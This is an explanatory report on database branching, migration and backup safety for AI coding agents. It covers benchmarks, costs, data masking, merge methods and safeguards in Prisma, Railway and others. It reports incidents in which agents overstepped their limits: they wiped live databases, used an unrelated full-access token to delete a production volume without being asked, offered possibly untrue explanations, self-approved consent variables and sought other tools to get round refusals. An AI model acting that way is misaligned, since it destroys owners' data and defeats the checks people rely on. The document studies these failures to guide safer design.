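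Dolt had no such limit, but it read data slowly. The researchers compared speeds on smaller versions of the workloads that both systems could finish. Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and up to 1,500 times slower at switching between them, while Dolt's reads took up to 4,000 times as long as Neon's. The largest gap came from the simulation's queries, but Dolt was faster when a query looked up a single row.

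Neon gives each branch its own server, so its total capacity grew almost in proportion as the researchers added branches and read from all of them at once. Dolt's capacity stopped growing at four branches, so several agents running heavy queries on one Dolt server would slow each other down.

The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in the comparison. They ran Dolt on a machine they controlled, but used Neon's hosted service because they couldn't get its open-source version to run reliably. Neon's times therefore include network delays and server startup in a busy commercial system. The researchers argue that the main differences are too large for the network to explain, but they treat Neon's storage figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude. Neon reported no storage for the first 15 minutes of a run, and its hourly updates may have missed branches that the script had already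 deleted.

Neon's slower branching is unlikely to matter for most app-building platforms. Dange and colleagues report that Lakebase, which uses the same technology, usually starts a server in under half a second. An owner who sends 20 prompts would wait about ten seconds a day, but creating 1,000 branches one after another for a search would add more than eight minutes. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) makes a similar distinction between developers, who keep a few branches for a long time, and searches that need hundreds or thousands of temporary ones.

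*Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), from Columbia's DAP Lab, says that today's production workloads don't yet fully stress these databases. Its results are better evidence about large automated searches than about a shop owner with three agents.

### DoltHub's reply

DoltHub accepted the main results in June 2026 and wrote that there was "no good excuse" for a query that took 4,000 times as long as on Neon. It said most of the slower queries were within a factor of two to five.

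Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) reproduced two of the slow queries and compared their speed on Doltgres and ordinary PostgreSQL. The first, which fetched about 100 neighbouring orders, took 1,032 milliseconds on Doltgres and 1.5 on PostgreSQL, because Doltgres read all 150,000 orders instead of using its index. After a fix, it took 1.6 milliseconds. The second, from the simulation, combined stock records with order lines. DoltHub reduced its time from 44 seconds to 4, still about 18 times slower than PostgreSQL.

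This partly contradicts *BranchBench*, which attributes the slow reads to Dolt's tree of chunks and reports that reads get slower as branches and changes accumulate. The tree can't have been the main reason the first query was slow, since DoltHub fixed the problem without changing how Dolt stores data. DoltHub says that speeding up the second query further would probably require reading the disk more efficiently, and that Dolt can't yet split such a query among several processors as PostgreSQL does.

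DoltHub measured only these two queries, not the whole benchmark. It scheduled Doltgres 1.0 for 6 August 2026 and published more speed improvements a week after that date. The factor of 4,000 is therefore out of date for Dolt, but nobody has shown that the current version would finish the tree search or the simulation in two hours.

### The cost of idle branches

Agents that create branches quickly also leave many behind. According to a Neon price guide from November 2026, a project includes ten branches, and each extra one costs $1.50 a month on paid plans. Neon shuts down an idle server after five minutes by default, so an unused branch normally adds no compute charges.

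If the shop's agents create 20 branches a day and never delete any, they will have 600 after 30 days. If an agent uses each branch for ten minutes on a small server with 1 GB of memory, computing for all 600 costs about $4, including the five idle minutes before each shutdown. If each branch holds 10 MB of changes, storage costs about $2 a month. But the fee for 590 extra branches is $885 a month. On the free plan, the agents would run out of branches on the first day, because Neon refuses to create an eleventh.

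Paid customers can turn off the automatic shutdown. One small server that runs all month costs about $19, and 20 of them would use up the default limit on live branches. Neon reports usage for each branch, which helps an owner find the expensive ones.

The simplest remedy is for the platform to delete an agent's branches when the task ends, and to regularly clean up after tasks that crashed. Because this clean-up is an automated mass deletion, it should remove only branches the platform has recorded as temporary. It also has to delete child branches before their parents. In the loyalty example, Neon can't delete B1 while its child B3 exists.

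The agent needs B1 only as a point to return to, so the platform could instead follow Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent* and save the database with the empty `tier` column as a snapshot.

### Real customers' data in a branch

A branch of the production database gives an agent realistic data to test with, including customers who share an email address and old orders with missing values. It also gives the agent every customer's name, address and purchase history. When the agent queries these records, the results usually go to the company that runs the AI model and may also end up in logs or test reports.

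Branches also make it harder to delete personal data. If a customer asks the shop to erase their account, the owner may delete it from production and forget that a dozen branches still contain it.

Masking replaces personal details with invented ones before the agent gets access. Neon offers branches in which it has already anonymised personal data. A simple version for the shop could look like this:

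```
UPDATE customers
SET name = 'Customer ' || id,
    email = 'customer' || id || '@example.com';
```

This masking protects the names and email addresses but makes the data less realistic. Every customer now has a different email address, so the branch no longer contains the married couple whose shared address would expose a faulty rule before it reached production. A better mask would always replace the same address with the same invented one, preserving the duplicate.

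Masking also misses personal details in unexpected places. A delivery note might read "leave it with Anna at number 12", and a command that changes only the `name` and `email` columns would not mask it. Somebody has to decide which columns are sensitive, and check again whenever an agent adds one.

Masking also reduces the storage that a branch saves. Masking a 10 GB customer table rewrites nearly all of it, so the branch no longer shares those 10 GB with production. Doing this separately for 20 agents would add about 200 GB. The platform can instead mask one branch and create each agent's branch from it, so they all share the masked data. It then has to replace the masked branch periodically as its data gets older.

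Invented data is enough for many tasks. An agent that changes the colour of the checkout button doesn't need real customer data, so a platform can reserve branches of the production database for work such as testing a migration.

### Running several attempts at once

When branches take few resources to create, a platform can give the same task to several agents and keep the best result. Four agents could each design a loyalty scheme on a separate branch, starting from identical data. The platform would run the same tests on all four, choose one and delete the others. DoltHub's *Agentic Branching with Data* (2025) demonstrates the idea by having Anthropic's model Claude write players with different strategies for the game Battleship.

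If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make 50 attempts at each of a set of database questions. When they broke the queries into parts, often less than 10–20% of the parts were distinct. This suggests that the attempts were far from independent, although it measures similar work rather than shared errors.

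In that study, success rates rose by 14% to 70% as the researchers allowed more requests, in parallel or in sequence. The models were small and are now old, and the questions only required reading data, so the agents didn't need branches. *BranchBench* cites earlier work in which tree search raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%. An agent that already succeeds most of the time has much less to gain from more attempts, and four attempts cost about four times as much in model fees as one.

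The platform also needs a rule for choosing which attempt to keep. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes keeping the first attempt that an agent commits and automatically invalidating the rest. The paper's system does this for files and running programs, not databases. The rule saves time when any correct answer will do, as in fixing a bug. For the loyalty tiers, it might keep a scheme that passes the tests but makes half the customers gold, and discard a more sensible one from a slower agent.

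Choosing the best attempt means comparing the branches. *BranchBench* lists no system that can combine data from several branches in one query, so its script queries each branch separately and then compares the answers. DoltHub disputes this, saying Dolt can join and total data across branches directly. Separate queries are manageable for four loyalty schemes, but to average 1,000 simulated months of orders, the platform would first have to connect to every branch.

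Whichever method it uses, the platform can only choose as well as its tests allow. If all four agents write code that totals customer spending without subtracting refunds, and no test includes a refund, the platform will pick a winner with that error.

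## Moving changes from a branch into the live database

Once a platform has chosen an agent's best attempt, somebody has to move the changes into the live database, which customers have been changing in the meantime. If a shop takes 50 orders an hour, a branch that an agent made three hours ago is missing the last 150 orders.

### Why databases don't merge the way code does

Git merges two versions of a program by comparing lines of text. If two people have edited the same line, Git stops and one of them has to choose between the edits. Longoria (2025), in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*, argues that this works for code because files are text, and that two databases that have diverged can't be merged safely.

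Suppose the shop had ten teapots in stock when the agent made its branch. Customers then buy three, so the live database has seven. The agent places a test order for one teapot on its branch, which now has nine. The right number is seven, because the test order wasn't real. But if the agent had changed ten to nine to correct a miscount, the right number would be six. A program can't distinguish these cases by comparing the figures.

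Most platforms avoid this problem by applying only the branch's schema changes to the live database. This keeps test orders out of the shop, but it can destroy live data when a schema change depends on a data change.

For example, the shop stores each customer's address in one column, as "12 High Street, Leeds, LS1 4AP". The owner wants to sort deliveries by city, so the agent runs three commands on its branch:

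```
ALTER TABLE customers
  ADD COLUMN street text, ADD COLUMN city text, ADD COLUMN postcode text;

UPDATE customers
  SET street   = split_part(address, ', ', 1),
      city     = split_part(address, ', ', 2),
      postcode = split_part(address, ', ', 3);

ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN address;
```

The second command splits each address at the commas. The agent then changes the app's code to use the new columns, and all its tests pass. If publishing applies only the first and third commands, the live shop gets three empty columns and loses every customer's address.

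*Rehearsing on a Neon preview branch*, a page from an online programming course, points out that passing tests show only that the schema change ran and that no typed code still refers to a dropped column. Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, recommends that a person also read the SQL with the live data in mind.

### Comparing schemas on Replit

When a user publishes an app, Replit compares the development and production schemas and generates the commands that would make the production schema match the development one. It uses an adapted version of drizzle-kit, a command-line tool. According to Plushcap's summary of Thom's post, Replit wanted a deterministic method, in which the same two schemas always produce the same commands. The method works for apps in any programming language. Replit tests the commands on a temporary Neon branch of the production database before showing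 the user a preview and asking for approval.

The comparison covers only the two end states, so the agent's `UPDATE` has no effect on it. In the address example, it shows three new columns and one missing column. Replit warns the owner that removing `address` could delete data, and may ask whether the column was renamed. If the owner says no, the addresses are lost. If the owner says that `address` became `street`, the whole address ends up in `street` and the other two columns stay empty, though someone can still repair that.

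In the Replit forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had worked with databases since 1989 described the same limit. The user wanted to change a text column into one that accepts only a fixed list of values, but couldn't find a way to convert the existing values while publishing.

Replit also doesn't carry over functions, procedures or triggers (commands a database runs automatically when data changes). If the agent wrote a trigger that lowers the stock after each order, it would work in development but be missing from the live shop, which would keep selling teapots after they ran out.

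The reviewer is usually the app's owner, who may not know what a column is for. In *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer*, a user reports that publishing would have dropped an `idempotency_key` column from three tables, although the columns still existed in development. The user knew the columns prevented duplicate transactions and asked Replit for help, but was still waiting on the ninth day. An owner who didn't know what the columns did might well have approved the change.

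Other users report that publishing stopped altogether. In *Failed to check for database diff*, the comparison crashed for a user with nearly 1,000 tables. In *Blocker*, a user whose migration failed on a version mismatch could only cancel or overwrite production. Overwriting copies the development database over the live one, which makes it a dangerous option to offer someone trying to clear an error. These individual complaints don't establish how often such failures happen.

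An owner who regrets a change that went through has to restore the production database in place and roll back the code. If they notice the missing addresses two hours after publishing, they lose 100 orders. *Deploy requests* describes a better arrangement at PlanetScale, another database host, where developers can undo a schema change and keep the data that customers have written since. PlanetScale also warns reviewers when a change would drop a table or column. Coutermarsh, in *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes*, traces this feature to a rename.

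### Replaying migration files on Supabase

Supabase carries over the migrations themselves. When an agent creates a branch through Supabase's connector, the branch starts with production's migrations, so it has the shop's tables but no customer records unless someone loads test data. The agent adds its own migrations to the branch, and the `merge_branch` tool then applies them to production, along with any edge functions (small programs that run on Supabase's servers). A migration can contain an `UPDATE`, so this method can convert the addresses as well as change the columns.

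However, agents that follow Supabase's guidance could leave the `UPDATE` out of the migration. Supabase tells them to make schema changes with `apply_migration`, which records each one, and to run other queries with `execute_sql`. An agent that followed this literally would add and drop the columns with `apply_migration` and convert the addresses with `execute_sql`. `merge_branch` would then carry over only the column changes, with the same result as on Replit.

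Even a complete migration may not run on real addresses until it reaches production. "Flat 3, 12 High Street, Leeds, LS1 4AP" has four comma-separated parts, so the agent's command would store "Flat 3" as the street, "12 High Street" as the city and "Leeds" as the postcode. PostgreSQL would report success, and the next command would delete the only correct copy of the address.

A merge can also happen without anyone reviewing it. On paid plans, the connector offers its branching tools by default unless the developer has chosen read-only mode, so an agent can merge its own branch into production. The connector requires an agent to confirm the cost before creating a branch, but it requires no confirmation before a merge. Any approval has to come from the program that runs the agent, and some developers switch those approvals off.

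None of the connector's branching tools undoes a merge. `reset_branch` returns a development branch to an earlier migration but doesn't change production. A developer could write another migration that joins the three columns back into one address, but recovering the flat's postcode would require a backup, because the agent's command never copied the fourth part of the address.

Netlify replays migration files too, but it tries them first on a branch that holds a copy of the production data. The owner could see the odd cities there before publishing. When the owner publishes the new version, Netlify applies the migration to production and releases the code only if the migration succeeds.

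### Replacing production with a Neon snapshot

For platforms on Neon, Longoria recommends replacing the whole production database. The platform keeps two independent branches, `prod` and `dev`, which start identical. Agents work on temporary branches of `dev`, and the platform applies the changes it wants to keep to `dev` with migration files or scripts. To publish, it takes a snapshot of `prod` in case it needs to roll back, then takes a snapshot of `dev` and restores the `dev` snapshot over `prod`.

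Copying the entire database to `prod` brings over the converted addresses along with the new columns. The owner can also review the app before publishing, with exactly the data it will have. But the shop loses every change customers have made since the platform last copied `prod` to `dev`. If that was at noon on Monday and the owner publishes at noon on Thursday, the live shop loses 3,600 orders.

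Longoria warns about this, but mentions only data written after the snapshot of `prod` at the start of publishing. The loss is larger because `dev` never received the earlier orders either. They remain in the old production branch that Neon sets aside, and somebody has to copy them across. Rolling back to the earlier snapshot of `prod` would also lose the orders placed since publishing.

The method suits a website whose editors work only in previews and whose visitors only read. Longoria says that platforms whose users write to production have to move those writes elsewhere or reconcile them afterwards. A shop with steady orders that reconciles them afterwards has to do the merge that the snapshots were supposed to avoid.

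### Merging rows in Dolt

Dolt can merge the rows themselves by comparing both branches with the version they started from (a three-way merge). If only one branch changed a value, Dolt keeps the change. If both changed the same value differently, it records a conflict for someone to settle. The shop's new orders would merge with an agent's corrections to old customer records without a conflict. The teapot count would conflict because it went from ten to seven on one branch and from ten to nine on the other.

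A merge without conflicts can still produce bad data. Suppose the agent waives the delivery fee on a €60 order, because orders above €50 qualify, while the customer removes an item, reducing the order to €30. The two changes are in different columns, so Dolt combines them and the €30 order gets free delivery.

The agent's `UPDATE` converted addresses only for the customers on its branch, so whoever merges it has to convert the addresses of everyone who has signed up since the branch was created before dropping the old column. Dolt can list the changed rows for a reviewer, but few people will read 8,000 converted addresses. To undo the merge, a user can return the main branch to its previous version and lose the orders placed since the merge, or copy the old addresses back from that version.

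### The Prisma shadow-database incident

Some migration tools test migrations on a disposable database, which causes trouble if the database isn't actually disposable. Prisma makes a widely used library that lets an app's code read and write its database, and that also generates migrations. Prisma's *About the shadow database* says that older versions use a second, temporary database to detect problems. Prisma empties this shadow database, replays the project's migration files in it and examines the resulting schema. Prisma normally creates the shadow database itself, but *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that hosting companies often don't allow this, so the developer has to supply the address of one.

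In July 2026, an agent supplied the wrong one. The developer described the incident on Reddit's r/Anthropic forum, in a post called "and just like that Opus 5 ultracode wipes the entire database". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. The fullest account is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (2026). The developer was reworking part of a personal website and had connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database, with permission to run commands and fix the schema unsupervised.

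The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that sounds harmless because it compares schemas, but it specified the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which had held nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Prisma didn't recreate two of the tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, even as empty tables, because the old migrations didn't include them.

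Unlike Lemkin's agent on Replit, this one stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done. Antipov reports that the developer recovered only part of the data from backups, found more elsewhere, and then had to rebuild the site and fill it again. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

People have made the same mistake, apparently without an agent. On 17 July, yousefnijim (2026) reported on Railway's forum, in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, that a `migrate diff` had emptied all 37 tables of a live database, including the records of about 31 users and 22 businesses. On 8 August, jguilhermesl (2026) reported another case in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*. Neither post mentions an agent. Railway told both users, much as it had told denseflux, that it could not recover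 the data.

Prisma's developers had already removed the option by then. In April 2026 a reviewer approved happinessee's *fix(schema-engine): remove reference to removed --shadow-database-url flag from error message*, which removed a leftover mention of it. So the July and August projects were probably running older versions. An agent uses whichever version a project has installed, so a safer release doesn't protect projects that haven't upgraded.

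### Prisma's case against warnings

Madden, who leads development of Prisma 8, published his post two days after the Reddit incident. He argues that warnings don't work on agents, partly because database tools often print instructions for bypassing them. One such message recommends the `--accept-data-loss` flag "to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to complete the command takes this as its next step. Madden cites a case where an agent was warned about one field and ended up dropping 87 tables.

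A few incidents can't show how often agents heed warnings. Madden says Prisma empties a shadow database without any prompt, so the shadow-database case isn't evidence about whether agents heed them. It is much better evidence for his other argument, that toolmakers should remove dangerous operations from their tools.

Prisma had first tried blocking agents. Since August 2025, when its command-line tool detects that a known agent is running it, it has refused to run `prisma migrate reset --force`, which wipes a database, until the user consents. The agent passes on that consent by setting a variable, but it could also set the variable without asking. Sundarani therefore suggests a written rule that agents must never approve their own actions. In version 7.9.0, Prisma extended the check to `db push --accept-data-loss`, which it had previously missed, and removed the reset tool from its own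 connector for agents.

Prisma 8 goes further, with no reset command and no need for a shadow database. It plans a migration without connecting to any database, by comparing two versions of a "contract", a file that describes the tables an app needs. The `db update` command, meant for development, stops if a change would destroy data and lists what would be lost. An agent can still add `-y` to proceed, but this accepts only the listed losses. Migrations also include checks that run before and after each operation, and a label that marks destructive operations.

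Each database has a marker that records which version of the contract it matches, and a migration planned for a different version won't run. This stops a migration sent to the wrong database, as Madden says, but only when the two databases are at different versions. Just after a shop publishes, development and production are at the same version, so the check will pass if the agent runs its next migration with the production address by mistake.

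### When the agent uses a different tool

These safeguards are part of Prisma, so an agent with the production password can bypass them by connecting to the database without Prisma. The table applies Madden's description of Prisma 8 to the shop.

| What the agent runs on production | What Prisma 8 does |
|---|---|
| `db update`, after removing `address` from the contract | stops and lists the column, but drops it if the agent adds `-y` |
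| a migration planned for a different contract version | stops before changing anything |
| `DELETE` without a condition, through the app's Prisma code | blocks it, if the developer has set up that check |
| `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN address`, in another SQL program | nothing at the time, but reports the mismatch at its next check |
| `DELETE FROM customers`, in another SQL program | nothing |

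The last command leaves the schema unchanged, so a later comparison with the contract should show no differences. Sundarani gives `DROP TABLE` run from another program as an example of what Prisma can't stop, and Madden concedes that no tool can restrain a program that has the database credentials. Prisma 8 should prevent many accidents by agents that work only through it. But Madden describes agents that look for another way when a tool refuses a command, and such an agent can open a different program.

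Madden proposes taking the password away. A planned service, the Prisma Migration Runner, would instead let an agent request a migration with a token. The service would test the migration on a copy of production, or back up the live database and then run it. In July Madden described this as coming soon, but in September *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* (Madden, 2026) described testing migrations on a copy of production only as something Prisma could add. Prisma has a commercial interest in the idea because the runner would work only with databases it hosts. Still, a narrower credential would address the weakness shown in the table, though it wouldn't help if somebody approved a bad migration.

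### Removing old data in stages

A destructive change does much less harm if the old data stays in place until the new version has proved itself. Prom, in *Safety Database Migration Rules*, sets out a sequence for renaming a column, and it works for the shop's addresses as well:

1. Add `street`, `city` and `postcode`, and leave `address` alone. The existing code keeps working.
2. Publish code that writes every new or changed address to both the old and the new columns, but still reads `address`.
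3. Copy the existing addresses into the new columns and check the result.
4. Publish code that reads the new columns.
5. Some weeks later, stop writing to `address` and drop it.

The second step has to come before the third. Otherwise, a customer who moves house after the copying but before the switch would end up with the old address in the new columns. In the third step, a query can find the addresses that don't split into three parts:

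```
SELECT id, address FROM customers
WHERE array_length(string_to_array(address, ', '), 1) <> 3;
```

This would list Flat 3, and the owner could correct it from the original text. If the new pages have problems after the fourth step, the owner can republish the previous code without restoring anything or losing any orders, provided the app has kept writing to `address`.

A snapshot before each step is still useful, especially before the bulk copy in step three and the deletion in step five. The owner should keep the last snapshot until customers have had time to report problems, in case the addresses need to be copied back.

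The stages also help when two versions of an app run at the same time. *Production-safe migrations*, from the same online course, tells reviewers to read the SQL that will run and ask whether a `DROP` would break an old version that is still serving visitors. By the fifth step, no running version should need `address`.

On Replit, the third step takes some extra work because publishing doesn't carry over data changes. The owner can run the copying command in the production database's SQL console, though Replit offers only limited support for this. The owner can also have the agent build the conversion into the app, since the app can write to production. Lovable's default way of changing columns already covers most of the sequence.

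An agent can write all five steps in a few minutes, but the owner gains almost nothing if it also runs them that quickly. The weeks before the final step give customers time to notice a wrong address while the right one still exists. An agent can easily skip an instruction to wait, so the platform should enforce the delay, for example by rejecting any migration that drops a column the live app has used in the past month.

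## Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A pre-migration snapshot is useful only if it still exists when the owner needs it. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database with a single request, and the company's backups disappeared from view at the same time.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway hosted PocketOS's production database on a volume, a disk that holds a service's data. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted that volume on Friday 24 April (the date in the AI Incident Database).

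The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it found that a credential didn't match. Without being asked, it decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It searched for a Railway access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent used it to send one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

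When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. As with Lemkin's agent, this explanation may be plausible but untrue, though it fits Railway's description of its storage. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is that volume in one environment. The agent's request named a volume but no environment, so it may well have applied to both staging and production.

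PocketOS had rules against this. The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. It didn't mention disks, but the agent took it to cover them. Like Lemkin's code freeze, the rule was only a written instruction to the agent.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower kinds, including tokens that work only in one project or one environment, and says the token in this case covered Crane's whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token for staging alone would presumably have prevented the deletion, so Railway is right that the customer had a safer option. But the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict only where a token may be used, not what it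 may do there. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, and Railway doesn't seem to have offered one.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. The most recent backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing the newest customers for accounts that were missing from the restored database.

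### How the data came back

Crane used X to tell Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, about the deletion within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but that figure probably comes from Crane's post, and his customers were already working from the old backup when he wrote it. The live data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Cooper both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

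So the restore itself was quick, and PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for somebody who could start it.

The two sides explain the missing backups differently. Crane says Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted them too. He quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the request set off a "cascading delete", which removes a record and everything that depends on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre.

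Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, and Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway has not said which copy it used. If the cascading delete only hid the ordinary backups, Railway may have made them visible again. Otherwise it must have used a disaster backup or the remains of the deleted disk. Cooper told ABC News that Railway maintains both user backups and disaster backups, which does not show which copy it used. Neither side has said how old the recovered copy was.

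Railway doesn't seem to offer its disaster backups to everyone who loses data. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume with the same `volumeDelete` request and asked for any snapshot Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention a disaster backup. On 10 April, in *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, thwu1 (2026) described losing an entire project to Anthropic's coding agent. Other users suggested ways to restore it, but the thread ends without a recovery.

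Both of those customers were on Railway's Pro plan. Crane's post had 6.8 million views within days, and he was in direct contact with the chief executive. Publicity may not be why he got his data back, since Railway may have helped the others privately. Still, customers planning for data loss should expect the answer antjanlaban got.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

A soft delete marks data as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. Railway already had soft deletes for volumes, which it introduced in August 2025 after years in which deleting a volume was final (Railway, 2025). When someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before removing the data and emailed a link for restoring it. The API skipped the delay because Railway had built it for scripts that expect a command to run immediately. The API, which agents are most likely to use, therefore had weaker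 protection than the dashboard.

Railway closed the gap within days of the PocketOS deletion. "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database," says Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), referring to the command-line program that the agent had used. A `volumeDelete` request should now work like this:

1. Railway accepts the request and schedules the volume for removal in 48 hours.
2. It also delays deleting the volume's backups, so they no longer vanish at once.
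3. Until the 48 hours are up, the owner can cancel the deletion.
4. After that, Railway removes the data for good.

A customer's complaint from August 2026 suggests that the delay is real. In the thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), the customer had tried to delete an unwanted volume in several ways. Each attempt was reported as successful, but the volume remained. Railway replied automatically that the volume was already in its 48-hour period and that nobody, including staff, could shorten it. This means an agent can't speed up a deletion by trying again.

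The change may not cover everything, though. On 18 June, seven weeks after the changelog, whoszsubham (2026) reported in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* that they had deleted a live project from the command line while clearing out empty ones. Someone replying for Railway said that deletions through the command line or the API were immediate and permanent, and only the dashboard had a grace period. Either that person had old information, or Railway had added the delay for volumes but not for whole projects. Another forum reply, in pig113-collab's *Database lost*, says that "force-deleted" volumes can't be recovered either, which implies that some way around the delay exists or used to exist.

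An agent could also delete backups directly, because Railway's API has a command for this that accepts the same tokens. Railway has said that it delays removing backups when their volume is deleted, but that delay may or may not apply when a program deletes a specific backup.

### What a delayed deletion misses

A soft delete helps only when someone deletes a whole object and someone else notices soon. Most mistakes that agents make inside a database don't look like deleted objects to the hosting company.

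| What the agent does to the shop | Does a 48-hour soft delete help? |
|---|---|
| deletes the volume on Monday, and the owner notices on Tuesday | yes |
| deletes a volume of old invoices on Friday at 17:00, and the owner notices on Monday | no, the period ended on Sunday |
| wipes the volume but keeps it | no |
| runs `TRUNCATE orders` | no |
| overwrites every customer's address | no |

In the last two rows, the disk itself is healthy. In September 2026, pernorrgren found that all the main tables of a live course platform were empty (*Volume data loss*). Railway's automated reply said the volume was attached, healthy and still held about 1 GB, so the problem was inside the database. Nobody had turned on backups, and Railway said it couldn't recover data lost in this way. Point-in-time recovery would have restored the data if the owner had enabled it beforehand.

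Railway treats wiping (emptying) a volume very differently from deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume, and the reply was that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that for a wiped one there was "no path forward". In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The sentence Crane quoted in April therefore remained true of wiping, even after Railway changed what happens on deletion. Before PocketOS lost its data, tlonny, who often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by accident, had asked how to protect the backups in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Another user replied that it didn't seem possible.

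The length of the period matters too. A shop will notice within minutes if its live database disappears, so 48 hours is generous. That is too short for data people rarely look at, such as old invoices, and an agent clearing up "unused" resources will tend to delete exactly that kind of data. Two weeks would comfortably cover the invoices. Amazon's cloud service can hold deleted disks and snapshots for as long as the customer specifies, according to AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin*.

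### Two reports about Railway's own agent

Railway also has its own agent, which customers can ask to manage their services. In May 2026, two customers reported that it had destroyed their data, but neither report was accurate as first written.

The first followed an outage on 19 May. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) wrote that during recovery attempts, Railway's agent had replaced the database's original volume, which held 433 MiB of data, with a new, empty one. A week later, a reply on the thread said the 433 MiB were still on the volume. The outage had corrupted the write-ahead log, so PostgreSQL couldn't start. The agent had apparently not destroyed anything, though it remains unclear whether it ever attached an empty volume.

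The data still existed, but the customer couldn't get at it. The advice in the reply was to make a backup first and then run `pg_resetwal`, a PostgreSQL tool that discards the damaged log so that the server can start, at the risk of losing the last few transactions. The customer answered that the Hobby plan didn't allow backups, which denseflux later believed too, and that the command failed because it was running under the wrong system account. The thread ends there.

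On 26 May, danniel-porto (2026) posted screenshots in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that seemed to show the agent deleting a volume and making a new one. Railway pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded"; the agent had only proposed them. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's agent has to stage destructive changes, which wait in a list until the user approves them. The staging worked here, although the agent had told the user that the data was gone.

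### Who can delete the backup

Crane's main complaint about Railway's backups was that they sat in the "same blast radius as the original". A backup protects data from an agent only if the credential that can destroy the data can't also destroy the backup. Keeping more copies, or storing them farther apart, doesn't help if the agent can delete them all with one token.

The same pattern occurred on a different cloud in early 2026, when DataTalks.Club, which runs free data engineering courses, lost its database. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote that Claude Code had removed the site's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources from a written description. This deleted both the database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about a day later. Like Crane, Grigorev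 depended on a copy he hadn't known about and couldn't restore himself.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor, recovered his notes from Dropbox's version history. Dropbox keeps earlier versions of a file on its own servers, so a program that deletes or overwrites the file on someone's computer doesn't erase them. Customers can also restore an old version without waiting for support staff. An agent that could log in to the Dropbox account might be able to do more damage.

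Railway's customers can't easily check whether its built-in backups meet the rule. In *Backup security / reliability*, char-perc asked where Railway stores the backups and how it protects them, and was told that Railway doesn't disclose this publicly. Railway does say that the backups are copy-on-write, and it charges only for data they don't share with the volume. This suggests that a backup, like a branch, relies partly on the same stored blocks as its original.

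For the worst case, Railway recommends that customers use PostgreSQL's `pg_dump` program to make a dump, a file containing the whole database, and store it elsewhere. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only offsite dumps survive if somebody deletes the volume or the project. The guide includes a small program that makes a dump every night at 03:00 and uploads it to a storage bucket.

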